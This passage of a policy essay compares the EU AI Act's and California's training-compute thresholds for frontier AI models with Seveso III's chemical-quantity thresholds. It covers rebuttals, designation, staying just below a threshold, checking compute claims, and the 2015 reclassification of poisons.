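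Taking a cube root shrinks errors, as the estimates for Beirut showed, but nobody knows whether the links from compute to harm shrink errors or magnify them. A small fall in loss can add little new capability, or it can enable a model to finish an attack that it previously abandoned halfway.

An explosion equal to 11 tonnes of TNT, like the one at West, would have had the same reach a century earlier. By contrast, the compute needed for a given AI ability may have halved every eight months since October 2023, when the 10^26 threshold was set. If so, a developer in December 2026 could use about 4 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the EU's threshold, to match what 10^26 would have achieved in October 2023.

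## Arguing that a quantity above the threshold is not dangerous

Training compute is only loosely linked to what a model can do, so some models above 10^25 FLOP will be less capable than the AI Act presumes. The Act lets a provider argue that such a model does not belong in the systemic-risk class. Operators who store chemicals above a Seveso threshold have no such procedure, and neither do AI developers in California.

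### From the training plan to the notification

Suppose a company plans to train a general-purpose model with 120 billion parameters on 22 trillion tokens and sell access to it in the EU. Training will take about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The company settles its plan on 1 March, starts training on 1 April and runs its chips at a steady rate for 100 days.

Under *Article 52*, the Act's text on procedure, the company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will meet the threshold. The Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the main training run, so the deadline here is 15 March, before the model exists. A company whose estimate is below 10^25 must notify the Commission later if the total is going to pass the threshold.

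In the notification, the company gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the calculation, including any approximations. The company submits the notification through EU SEND, a confidential online system, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The duties of a systemic-risk provider begin on 3 June, 63 days into the run, when the model's compute passes 10^25.

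This procedure applies only to general-purpose models, so some models with a great deal of training compute never enter it. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech. It generates text and was trained with ten times the indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP, but it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. The same goes for models that only play chess or predict the weather. The provider can reach this conclusion without a decision from the Commission. Conversely, a model below 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

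### What the company can argue

With its notification, the company may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The most direct argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The company bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

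The main evidence is the model's test results, which in March the company can only forecast, for example from those of smaller models. The Commission also strongly advises the company to describe anything else that affects the model's abilities, such as its design, training data, expected use of tools and how much text it can handle at once. The case is harder to make the further the model is above the threshold, because the Commission considers the size of the excess.

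Forecasts are weak evidence that a model is not dangerous, because scaling laws predict loss rather than particular abilities. Test results are better evidence, but a company that wants a low score has little reason to draw out its model's full abilities. The European Commission says in its FAQ that it may consider information submitted after the notification, so a company could send forecasts with its notification and test results later.

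Because the test compares a model with the most advanced ones, it gets easier to pass as others improve. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was one of the strongest open models of 2024. A provider that notified the Commission of an equally capable model in December 2026 could show that the model was far behind the leaders. The Commission accepts this and does not treat high-impact capabilities as a fixed level. Individual decisions can therefore correct for an outdated threshold.

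A model does not become less dangerous because a better one exists. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon in 2024, the same model could do so in 2026. Judging a model's danger by comparing it with the leading models makes sense only if society's defences improve about as fast as those models do, which is far from certain.

The company cannot use its safeguards to argue that its model presents no systemic risk. The Commission regards training a model to refuse dangerous requests as a way of managing systemic risk, so it can help the company meet its duties but does not exempt the company from them. A company could still argue that a highly capable model presents no systemic risk even without safeguards, but the guidelines contain no example of such a model.

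### The Commission's decision

Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must show the company a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the Commission's file. The Commission must give reasons whether it accepts or rejects the arguments. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision.

The duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments, so the company bears the burden of any delay. If the Commission accepted the arguments on 1 July, the company would have had the duties of a systemic-risk provider for four weeks. Those duties would never have begun if the Commission had accepted the arguments before 3 June.

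Even after the Commission accepts a company's argument, the company must notify it again if the facts change substantially, for instance because further training has made the model much more capable, or if the company learns that the information it gave was substantially wrong or incomplete. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

| Event | Effect on the systemic-risk duties | What can happen next |
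|---|---|---|
| The model passes 10^25 FLOP | They begin | The Commission considers any arguments sent with the notification |
| The Commission rejects the arguments | They continue | The decision may set conditions for a later reassessment |
| The Commission accepts the arguments | They end when it informs the provider | The provider must notify again if the facts change substantially |
| The Commission designates a model using the Annex XIII criteria | They begin when it informs the provider | The provider can request reassessment after six months |
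| The Commission designates a model that the provider failed to notify | They apply from when the model met the legal test | The Commission may fine the provider |

The six-month rule applies only to models that the Commission has designated using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The provider must give reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

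The Commission does not appear to have announced any decision on a provider's arguments or any designation, or to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (European Commission, 2026), which announced the start of enforcement, mentions none of these. The enforcement reported in November in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) consisted of questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The lack of announcements is weak evidence that nobody has contested a classification, because Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish its decisions on providers' arguments.

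### A chlorine site above 25 tonnes

Suppose a chemical site holds 30 tonnes of chlorine, 5 more than the upper-tier quantity. The tanks are in a sealed building with equipment to absorb a leak, and the nearest house is five kilometres away. The operator may believe that no accident could hurt a neighbour.

The site is still in the upper tier, because the European Union defines the tiers by quantity alone. To leave the upper tier, the operator has to hold less chlorine, and it must tell the authority before making the change.

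The operator puts its evidence in its safety report. EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2010)781* (2012), a copy of the directive's annexes, lists the required contents. The operator must describe the surroundings, including the weather and geology, and set out the possible major accidents with their probability or the conditions in which they would occur. It must also show which areas each accident could affect, normally on a map, and review past accidents involving the same substances and processes. An operator that claims a leak could not reach the nearest house must therefore demonstrate this in a form the authority can check.

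A convincing report can lighten some later duties, such as those on external emergency plans and inspections, but the operator must write the report first.

Under the directive, a hazard is a property that could cause damage, and a risk is the likelihood of a particular effect. The chlorine in the sealed building is as poisonous as any other chlorine, so the hazard is unchanged even if the risk is low. The Commission reasons similarly when it refuses to count an AI company's safeguards.

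Evidence about the product itself can change which threshold applies. Flammable aerosols normally have thresholds of 150 and 500 tonnes. These rise to 5,000 and 50,000 tonnes if the operator can document that the cans contain no gases or liquids in the most flammable categories. A warehouse with 600 tonnes of aerosols could therefore be in the upper tier or outside the scheme, depending on whether the operator has this documentation.

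The directive also has a small rebuttable presumption, which applies to a less hazardous type of explosive called Division 1.4. The usual thresholds for these explosives are 50 and 200 tonnes, but if they are unpacked or repacked, the thresholds drop to 10 and 50 tonnes unless the operator shows that they still behave like Division 1.4 explosives. A site with 30 tonnes of repacked explosives would therefore be in the lower tier unless its operator could show this, which would put it outside the scheme. Like the AI company, the operator argues from what the thing can do rather than how carefully it is looked after.

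### Excluding a substance everywhere

Article 4 of Seveso III lets the EU exclude a substance from the scheme if, under both normal and reasonably foreseeable abnormal conditions, the substance cannot in practice release matter or energy that could create a major accident.

A member state that thinks a substance meets this test notifies the Commission and sends supporting data, including how the substance behaves in abnormal events such as a fire. The Commission can also start an assessment itself. The Commission considers the substance's physical form, its properties (such as how readily it spreads through the air) and, for a mixture, the maximum concentration. An operator cannot apply directly, so it would have to persuade its government or the Commission to act.

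Suppose a metal compound is very toxic to aquatic life, but most companies store it as solid blocks, which hardly dissolve. A site with 150 tonnes would be in the lower tier, which begins at 100 tonnes for this category. The solid form would support an exclusion. But if some factories grind the blocks into powder, or a fire could turn them into toxic fumes, the case would probably fail for every site, including those that only store blocks. An exclusion can also rely on packaging that is generic to the substance, but not on one operator's unusually strong building.

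If the assessment favours exclusion, the Commission may propose a law to the European Parliament and the Council of the EU. New legislation is necessary because the list of substances and quantities is part of the directive, and those two institutions did not give the Commission power to change the list alone. The Commission can update several of the other annexes, such as the one on the contents of safety reports.

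Article 4 is much harder to use than the AI Act's procedure. An AI provider has to persuade the Commission that one model is not among the most advanced. Excluding a chemical under Article 4 requires proof that it could not cause a major accident anywhere, and then the agreement of two legislatures.

Seveso II allowed a narrower exception for individual sites. If an operator convinced the authority that particular substances were in a state that could not create a major-accident hazard, the member state could limit the safety report to the remaining hazards. Under criteria the Commission adopted in 1998, substances could qualify because they were in solid form, because their packaging limited any release, or because they were stored in small quantities far enough from other dangerous substances. The exception shortened the report but left the site in the upper tier. Seveso III dropped the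 exception from its safety-report rules.

### Regulating below the threshold

A threshold can also miss something dangerous. The AI Act's preamble (copy published by Mishcon de Reya) says that thresholds should be strong predictors of a model's capabilities and risks, and that the Commission should be able to add individual models that the threshold misses.

Read literally, the legal test in the European Commission's text of Article 51 would cover a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP that matched the best in the world. In practice, the Commission does not expect providers of models below 10^25 FLOP to notify it or meet the systemic-risk duties unless it has designated their model. If any of Anthropic's frontier Claude models are below 10^25 FLOP, the Commission would therefore have to designate them before it expected Anthropic to do either.

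The Commission considers the criteria in Annex XIII when deciding whether to designate a model. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the first four as the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the training compute, and the types of input and output. Compute can also be expressed through other measures, such as the cost or energy consumption of training. In another set of answers, the European Commission adds evaluations of the model's capabilities, its number of users, its scalability and its access to tools. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

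These criteria cover several things that total training compute doesn't measure. A small model distilled from a much larger one could qualify because of its test results. Another model might qualify because it can act with little supervision, since the Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

The Commission first has to find such models. The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can help it do so. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can alert the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The panel first met only shortly before enforcement began in August 2026. People who work with AI providers can also report suspected violations to the AI Office through a confidential channel. In a 2026 regulation, the Commission set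 out how it can evaluate models with the help of independent experts.

No EU authority can designate a chemical site that holds less than the Seveso quantities. But the directive sets only a minimum, and the EU treaties let member states keep or introduce stricter environmental rules. France, for example, requires permits for many industrial sites that hold far less than a Seveso quantity. An operator just below the threshold may therefore still have substantial duties under national law, which can differ between countries.

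Seveso III provisionally assigns a substance or waste outside the CLP classification system to the most similar entry on its list if the material could cause a comparable accident under the conditions at the site. A tonne of unclassified waste that behaves like an H1 poison therefore counts towards H1's 5-tonne threshold. This rule extends the list to more materials, but the quantity must still reach a threshold.

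California's SB 53 makes no exceptions to its compute threshold. The developer of a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations cannot avoid the transparency report by showing that the model is weak. State officials also cannot designate a more capable model as a frontier model if it was trained with only 9 × 10^25 operations.

### Accuracy against certainty

The main argument for deciding case by case is that it reduces mistakes. A company gains little safety by studying the catastrophic risks of a model too weak to cause a catastrophe. Each such model also takes up the AI Office's time.

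The option to argue that something above the threshold is not dangerous matters less for chemicals than for AI models. Chlorine has the same properties in every country, so legislators can assess it once and apply the result everywhere. AI models are closer to new substances, each with unmeasured properties, so legislators could not assess them all in advance.

The two systems would also differ in how many cases they have to decide. If a tenth of the 11,059 Seveso establishments contested their tier, authorities in 27 countries would have more than 1,100 cases to decide, probably by somewhat different standards. Few companies can afford a training run of 10^25 operations, so the Commission should receive far fewer notifications, and it alone decides them.

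But a few wealthy companies, each with much to gain from a favourable decision, also have more room to lobby. They know their models better than the Commission does and run many of the tests themselves. They can also dispute what terms such as "most advanced" and "sufficiently substantiated" mean. An operator with 30 tonnes of chlorine has nothing to negotiate, and anyone who knows the quantity can check the site's tier.

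The explosion at Toulouse illustrates the risk of relying on an operator's own case that its stock is not dangerous. If the rules had allowed individual rebuttals, the operator could have argued in good faith that past experience made a detonation unlikely, and the authorities might have accepted this. The fixed rule did not prevent the accident, but it required a safety report, which inspectors could at least have challenged for leaving out the possibility of a detonation.

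The AI Act guards against such mistakes by placing the burden of proof on the provider and keeping the duties in force until the Commission decides. The protection is weaker once the Commission accepts the provider's argument, because the provider no longer has to evaluate the model for systemic risks and so may not discover that the argument was wrong.

A compromise modelled on the exception in Seveso II would keep a weak model in the class but give its provider less to prove. The Commission's guidelines already allow something similar, since they call for measures proportionate to the systemic risks. A provider with a weak model could therefore accept the classification and do a shorter assessment. This might cost less than contesting the classification, and the Commission would still receive reports of serious incidents.

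A fixed rule is easiest to defend where the duties it imposes are light. If California's rule wrongly includes a model, the developer has to do little more than produce a short report on the model's release and report critical incidents, at least if the company is not already a large frontier developer. Wrongly excluding a model matters more, because only a change in the law can bring it under the rule.

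## Sites and models just below a threshold

An operator holding 12 tonnes of chlorine can't get out of Seveso III's lower tier by argument, but it can by reducing its stock to less than 10 tonnes. A company planning a training run slightly above 10^25 FLOP can likewise plan a smaller one. Whether the public is safer as a result depends on how the operator or developer got below the threshold.

### Ways to hold less chlorine

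Suppose a waterworks uses 5 tonnes of chlorine a week to disinfect drinking water. It takes a 10-tonne delivery every fortnight and keeps 2 tonnes in reserve, so it has up to 12 tonnes on site.

The works could switch to bleach, which also disinfects water but is much less likely to send a cloud of poison gas across a town. Washington's main sewage works, Blue Plains, made this change soon after the attacks of September 2001. Seveso III does not fully reflect this large drop in danger. Matching the disinfecting power of 12 tonnes of chlorine takes about 105 tonnes of 12 per cent bleach, just over the 100-tonne threshold for the most severe aquatic category, so a works that held that much at once would still be in the lower tier.

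The site could instead keep using chlorine and take a 5-tonne delivery every week. Its largest stock would drop to 7 tonnes, but deliveries would double from 26 to 52 a year, and so would the number of times workers connect and disconnect hoses. Part of the danger would move to the roads, where the directive mostly does not apply.

Without changing the tanks, the owner could also divide them between two companies, since the summation rule covers only the chemicals under one operator's control.

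| Change | Chlorine on the land | Position under Seveso III | Effect on danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Up to 12 tonnes | Lower tier | None |
| Bleach instead of chlorine | None | Lower tier if the works holds 100 tonnes of bleach | Much lower |
| Weekly deliveries | Up to 7 tonnes | Outside | Lower on the site, but more journeys and handling |
| Two companies with 6 tonnes each | Up to 12 tonnes | Outside | None, or higher if the companies coordinate badly |

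A real reduction can also be very small. A site that cuts its chlorine from 10.1 tonnes to 9.9 leaves the scheme but still holds 98 per cent of the original amount.

### What operators have done

The best-documented reductions followed accidents. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête* (Bonfanti-Dossat and Bonnefoy, 2020), the report of a French Senate inquiry, describes two. After the Toulouse explosion, the maximum authorised stock at similar factories fell from 10,000 tonnes to 4,000. When the chemical company Lubrizol partly reopened its Rouen factory after a 2019 fire, it cut its stock of packaged finished products from 8,600 tonnes to 561 and its raw materials by 27 to 89 per cent, depending on the type.

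Despite Lubrizol's cut, the factory was still in the upper tier in April 2026, according to Géorisques (2026), the French government's website on risks. The cut also moved some of the hazard elsewhere. The company told the inquiry that it now received materials as needed and relied on partners to store raw materials and finished products. The senators favoured smaller stocks, but warned that these almost inevitably mean more road and rail transport. Local politicians had also raised concerns with them about dangerous goods standing in railway yards, including one at Sibelin, south of Lyon, in an industrial area with several Seveso sites.

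A case from Normandy comes closer to avoidance on paper. Inspectors checked the surroundings of the region's Seveso establishments between 2020 and 2022 and found one operator using a neighbouring building without authorisation, according to *Communication entre voisins* (2023), a summary by the regional environment authority, DREAL Normandie. The authority ordered the operator to put its legal position in order, and the operator gave up the building. The summary gives no motive, so the operator may have wanted to avoid scrutiny or may just have needed space.

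In the United States, a company that no longer has to follow the Risk Management Program must tell the Environmental Protection Agency within six months. Studies of the programme show only roughly how many sites leave because they hold less. About 4,700 sites that reported in the first round were missing from the group that researchers followed over the next five years, but these include sites that closed, failed to report or could not be matched, as well as any that reduced their stocks. A company that gives a smaller stock as its reason may be using less of the chemical, or may only be having it delivered more often.

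Operators do not appear to have left the European scheme in large numbers. Amec Foster Wheeler's *Analysis and summary of Member States' reports* (2017), a study for the European Commission, found 983 more establishments in 2014 than in 2011, 756 of them in the lower tier. The consultants found the increase surprising because the economy was growing so slowly. They suggested that industry had changed, that new hazard classifications had brought more sites in, or that authorities had become better at finding them. Some operators may still have left while others joined.

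Nobody appears to have published a test of whether European sites cluster just below the thresholds. Researchers could use Seveso notifications to look for clustering below the upper tier, for example by comparing the number of sites with 20 to 25 tonnes of chlorine with the number that have 25 to 30. A cluster might still reflect the standard sizes of tanks and deliveries. Notifications could not be used to detect clustering below the lower tier, because a site with 9.9 tonnes of chlorine does not have to notify anyone.

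### The warehouse beside Lubrizol

The 2019 fire destroyed storage areas at Lubrizol, which makes engine-oil additives, and at NL Logistique's warehouse next door. Lubrizol was an upper-tier site under Seveso III, which did not cover the warehouse. Yet the warehouse held about 8,000 tonnes of goods, about half of them Lubrizol's, according to *Fire on two industrial sites with adjoining storage areas* (2021) by BARPI, the French government's accident-analysis office.

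About 9,500 tonnes of products burned, 4,250 of them in the warehouse. Nobody died, but nine people spent a short time in hospital. The smoke plume was 22 kilometres long, and authorities restricted the sale of farm products in more than 200 municipalities.

Investigators could not establish whether the fire began at the warehouse or at Lubrizol's site, but the warehouse's contents and layout helped it grow. The warehouse had smoke detectors but no sprinklers or water reserve, and no staff were there at night. Lubrizol kept drums and large plastic containers outdoors less than 10 metres from the building. The warehouse did not have to produce a safety report.

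Much of what burned in the warehouse did not count as a fire hazard under Seveso III, so the warehouse was not a site just below a threshold. The Lubrizol liquids in it could burn, but their flash points (the lowest temperature at which a liquid gives off enough vapour to ignite) were above 93°C. Seveso III's flammable-liquid categories generally stop at 60°C. Chevet, Homobono and colleagues (2020), in *L’incendie « Lubrizol / NL Logistique » du 26 septembre 2019 à Rouen*, a report by government inspectors, note that specialists had almost unanimously considered a fire in such liquids a minor risk. The other goods that burned included more than 2,400 tonnes of food gum.

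The authorities also had the warehouse in the wrong category of French law. France regulates many sites below the Seveso thresholds at three levels: declaration, registration and authorisation. Inspectors knew the warehouse as a declared site, the level with the lightest regulation. Changes to the law had moved it to authorisation in 1992 and to registration in 2010, but its operator had not informed the authorities either time. France had about 450,000 declared sites, and inspectors visited them only after an accident, a complaint or a serious failure found by an outside inspection body. Bonfanti-Dossat and Bonnefoy concluded that such a site could stay in the wrong category indefinitely.

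This history is evidence of poor record-keeping rather than a plan to avoid Seveso III. Chevet and colleagues say the storage arrangement arose because the sites were neighbours, and Lubrizol had recently discussed buying all or part of the warehouse. Lubrizol was in the upper tier anyway, but the arrangement left thousands of tonnes of its products in a building without a safety report.

Inspectors in Normandy later found 225 regulated sites below the Seveso thresholds within 100 metres of a Seveso establishment. Of the declared sites, 21 had to correct their legal status, and several operators had not known that the law covered their sites. Eight sites received formal orders to improve safety measures such as fire detection, firefighting equipment and leak containment. Another had to move a liquefied petroleum gas tank that stood right beside a Seveso store.

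France responded partly by tightening the rules for sites below the thresholds. The French Senate cites an industry estimate that the new requirements would apply to 2,300 warehouses and 2,500 authorised or Seveso sites, and would cost €1 billion to €3 billion in total.

### How often accidents happen below a threshold

Upper-tier sites appear to be more dangerous than lower-tier ones, judging by the accident record. Amec Foster Wheeler counted 421 major accidents reported to the EU between 2000 and 2014. About 70 per cent happened at upper-tier sites and 17 per cent at lower-tier sites, and the tier was unknown for the rest. With the number of sites in 2014 as a rough guide, an upper-tier site was about five times as likely to have a major accident as a lower-tier one, or about three times as likely if all the accidents of unknown tier happened at lower-tier sites.

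There is no comparable accident rate for sites below both tiers, because the reporting duty covers only Seveso establishments. Sites below the tiers are so numerous that even a very low rate could matter. France had about 375 times as many declared sites as Seveso sites, so the two groups would have equal numbers of serious accidents if each declared site were 1/375 as likely to have one. Many declared sites hold nothing that could cause a disaster, but some hold large amounts of hazardous material. The stock at West in Texas, where 15 people died, was at most 12 per cent of the European threshold for its grade.

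### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, was one of the strongest models of its time and was far below every systemic-risk or frontier threshold. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

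That is a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold and about a thirtieth of the American states' 10^26. If the model had used all its parameters for every token, the same training would have taken about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. With the design it had, DeepSeek would have needed about 45 trillion tokens to reach 10^25. The later training that turned V3 into the reasoning model R1 raised the total to only about 4.1 × 10^24. (These figures leave out any private synthetic data, which the EU would count.)

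Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months before DeepSeek's V3, took more than 11 times as much compute to train. Yet DeepSeek reported higher scores for V3 on most of the tests for which it published results.

American export controls limited the chips that DeepSeek could buy, and training costs money, so the company had reason to economise whether or not it wanted to avoid the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began only the following August.

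### Whether developers keep training runs small on purpose

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) warned that compute thresholds could encourage developers to game them instead of addressing risks. Cohere, which develops AI models and so has a stake in their regulation, also expected more and more capable models to fall well below the thresholds. DeepSeek-V3 and several of Anthropic's Claude models have since confirmed this prediction. There appears to be no public evidence from 2025 or 2026 of a developer limiting a training run to avoid legal duties.

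Such evidence would be hard to find, because developers would want to use methods that save compute whatever the law requires, to get a better model for less money. Cohere lists removing duplicates from the training data, training on the answers of stronger models and teaching a model to use tools as such methods.

A developer planning a run slightly above the threshold would lose little by shrinking it to fall below. Under the scaling law of Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, cutting a run from 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to 9.9 × 10^24 would raise the model's loss by only about half a per cent. Cutting one from 10^26 to 10^25 would raise it by about 12 per cent, a large sacrifice for a company competing to have the best model. If developers avoid the threshold, there should therefore be unusually many models just below it and unusually few just above.

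There are too few models to test this properly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites estimates that in April 2025 about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10^25 FLOP and two had used more than 10^26, which leaves about 28 between the thresholds. It also reports that developers spend roughly ten times as much compute in total on models ten times larger, which implies similar numbers of models in each tenfold range.

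If the 28 models were spread evenly on that scale, fewer than three would fall between 10^25 and 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, and about the same number between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25. Five or more would fall in the lower range by chance about one time in seven, so finding that many would not be strong evidence that companies were avoiding the threshold. Most compute figures are also estimates by outsiders, and an error of 30 per cent could move a model across the threshold. The April 2025 count predates the EU's duties, so it could only have picked up avoidance by companies preparing for them.

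A developer could avoid the EU's duties by training a model above the threshold and not offering it in the EU, which would not produce a cluster of models just below the threshold. Kumar and Manning point out that the rules may make releasing such a model less attractive.

Anthropic disclosed information about its Claude models and called for a lower threshold. This is some evidence that it did not deliberately stay below the existing one, since a company trying to escape notice would have had little reason to do either.

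### Smaller stocks and more efficient training

Chlorine itself poisons people, so if a waterworks finds a way to disinfect the same amount of water with half the chlorine, it can keep half as much on the site, and half as much can escape. Halving the compute needed to train an equally capable model doesn't reduce the harm the model can do, because the training operations are over by the time anyone uses it.

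The AI equivalent of holding less chlorine is training a less capable model. A compute threshold encourages this only if the developer cannot make up for using less compute with better methods or data. DeepSeek-V3 shows that at least one developer could make up for a great deal of compute this way.

One defence of thresholds is that most developers are less efficient than the best. With the methods it used for Llama 3.1, Meta probably could not have built a model as capable as V3 below 10^25. The most efficient companies can get around the threshold, but a less efficient developer that wants to stay below it must accept a weaker model unless it can catch up with their methods.

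*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that if responsible developers reach a dangerous capability first, the delay before it spreads may give others time to understand it and prepare defences. A threshold helps with this if the first models with the capability are above it and their developers must test them and report on the risks.

That condition does not always hold, since some of the Claude models below 10^26 operations advanced the frontier. The leaders' efficiency advantage can also disappear quickly. DeepSeek published its methods and V3's parameters, so other developers could copy the methods, and anyone with enough computing equipment could run the model without training anything. The reply is therefore strongest for new capabilities that depend on methods a few companies keep secret, and weakest once someone has published a model with those capabilities.

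### Checking tonnes and checking operations

The threshold applies to a site's largest stock, but measuring the chlorine in a tank gives only the quantity on that day. To find out whether a site held 12 tonnes last month, an inspector needs delivery notes and stock records. If the tanks have room for only 9 tonnes, they cannot have contained 12, but if they have room for 15, they might have.

Inspectors sometimes give notice of their visits. Officials announced the April 2026 inspection at Lubrizol, which covered emergency plans among other subjects, seven weeks in advance. An operator with that much warning of a stock check could reduce the amount it stores before inspectors arrive.

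Stock records can also be poor. After the 2019 fire, Lubrizol and NL Logistique had to send the authorities three successive lists of what had been in the buildings before public bodies could use the information. In the French region of Bourgogne-Franche-Comté, operators of three-quarters of Seveso sites later said they had real-time or daily inventories, but only half of those said they used software to extract the information.

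American authorities had similar trouble with a separate programme to protect chemical sites from terrorism. Anderson (2019) told a US Senate committee that an audit for Congress, GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015), had found that the Department of Homeland Security used unverified figures from the sites to decide how dangerous a toxic release would be. By July 2015 the department had identified about 1,000 more sites that should have reported to it. The news site HSToday reports that the department later began making its own calculations of the risk of a toxic release. The programme has since ended, according to GAO's *Chemical Security*.

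AI regulators could calculate an upper limit on training compute from chip-hours and the chips' maximum speed, much as inspectors use a tank's capacity as an upper limit on what it holds. DeepSeek reported that pretraining V3 took 2.664 million chip-hours. Each chip could perform at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about twice as many 8-bit operations.

| What the regulator knows | Training compute |
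|---|---|
| Chip-hours, with every chip at its top 16-bit speed | At most 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Chip-hours, with every chip at its top 8-bit speed | At most 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Active parameters and training tokens | About 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

A regulator with only the chip-hours could not be sure whether V3 was above or below the EU's threshold. The parameter and token counts would show this if they were true, and the regulator could check them against the chip-hours. A total of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP implies that the chips averaged about 340 trillion operations a second, or 17 per cent of their top 8-bit speed, which is plausible because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If DeepSeek had claimed a tenth of that total, the implied average would have been less than 2 per cent of top speed, and the regulator would have had good reason to ask for the training logs.

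This check works only if the developer discloses all the chips it used. A company could train in several data centres and report only some of them, just as an operator could leave a neighbouring building out of its notification. Electricity records would help expose this, as would cloud providers' bills if the developer rents its chips.

Chemical inspectors also have a unit, the tonne, that everyone measures in the same way. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that there was no agreed standard for measuring training compute and that published estimates usually covered only the final pretraining run. The EU's guidelines now give detailed counting rules, but California's definition leaves more to interpretation, so two honest developers following it could report different totals for the same work.

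The penalties for getting the figures wrong also differ. In 2020, if an operator ignored an order to comply, a French authority could fine it up to €15,000, plus up to €1,500 for each day of delay, and could also suspend the site's operations. The maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose AI model in the EU is at least €15 million. A large fine deters false reporting only if the authority is reasonably likely to discover it.

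Both kinds of regulator know least about sites and models that are supposedly just below the threshold. A chemical operator that says it has 9 tonnes of chlorine sends no Seveso notification, and a developer that puts its training run at 9 × 10^24 FLOP sends none to the European Commission. If either figure is wrong, the authority may have no record to check it against. American officials compared their records with lists from state governments to find missing chemical sites, and by June 2018 they had identified 43 such lists from 34 states. The Commission could similarly compare the notifications it receives with large orders for chips or cloud computing.

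## The rewriting of the Seveso list when chemical classification changed

On 1 June 2015, the EU replaced both its system for classifying chemicals and the Seveso list that depended on it. Some chemical sites crossed a threshold as a result, even though the amount they stored had not changed.

Seveso II's list had ten hazard categories, such as "very toxic" and "highly flammable", whose definitions came from two older directives on classification. CLP, which follows a system agreed at the United Nations, came into force in January 2009 and fully replaced those directives in June 2015. Without a new list, Seveso II would have relied on definitions that no longer existed. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2010) therefore ruled out leaving the law as it was.

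The old categories for fire, explosion and harm to aquatic life had close equivalents in CLP, but the two classes for poisons, "very toxic" and "toxic", did not.

### Why the poisons did not fit

Both systems rank poisons mainly by the dose that kills half of a group of test animals, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A smaller lethal dose means a stronger poison. The table shows what happened to substances that are dangerous only when swallowed.

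| Lethal dose (mg/kg) | Old class | Seveso II, lower/upper (tonnes) | CLP category | Seveso III, lower/upper (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | Very toxic | 5 / 20 | 1 | 5 / 20 |
| 5 to 25 | Very toxic | 5 / 20 | 2 | 50 / 200 |
| 25 to 50 | Toxic | 50 / 200 | 2 | 50 / 200 |
| 50 to 200 | Toxic | 50 / 200 | 3 | Usually none |
| 200 to 300 | Harmful | None | 3 | Usually none |

A site with 30 tonnes of a poison in the second row was in the upper tier under Seveso II. Under Seveso III, the site is outside the scheme if it holds nothing else on the list. The 5-tonne threshold has not changed, but it now applies to a narrower group of stronger poisons.

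The limits also moved by different amounts for each route into the body. For vapours, the old "toxic" class matched CLP's Category 2, so all of Category 3 was new to the scheme. For dusts and mists, the old class ended where Category 3 ends. For skin contact, Category 3 extends to much weaker poisons than the old class did. No simple rule for converting old classes to new ones could have kept every substance in its old place in the scheme.

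### The Commission's options

All the main options gave Category 1 the old thresholds for very toxic substances and Category 2 those for toxic ones. They differed in which parts of Category 3 they included alongside Category 2. The European Commission estimated how many of the roughly 10,000 sites in the scheme would leave and how many others would join.

| Option | Parts of Category 3 included | Sites leaving | Sites joining | Net change |
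|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Swallowing; breathing in gases, dusts or mists | 324 | 131 | −193 |
| D | All routes | 314 | 342 | +28 |
| E | Breathing in any form | 415 | 10 | −405 |
| E* | Breathing in any form; skin contact | 405 | 221 | −184 |

Under every option, 314 sites would leave the scheme because their poisons moved from "very toxic" to Category 2. This figure is imprecise because it rests on only six of the 21 very toxic substances in the analysis and on a rough assumption that 30 per cent of sites were in the scheme because of poisons.

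The Commission considered adding a separate entry for each substance that would drop out, but decided against it because the same protection would not have applied to new substances that were just as toxic. It also rejected screening every substance individually because this was too complicated, although it would have preserved the scheme's coverage.

It preferred E*, reasoning that people in a major accident are most likely to breathe in a poison or get it on their skin. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU instead adopted a version of E, which leaves out skin contact in Category 3. They also counted a substance in Category 3 for swallowing as H2 if there is not enough information to classify it for breathing or skin contact, so better test data could take a substance off the list.

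The British government scientists Wilday, Fraser and colleagues made a separate estimate in *Estimating possible impact of the Seveso III Directive for the UK*. They used a survey of operators that gave them enough information on 188 sites, and scaled the results up to the country's 940. They expected option E to add about 15 British sites overall and E* about 25, whereas the Commission expected both options to reduce the number of sites across the EU.

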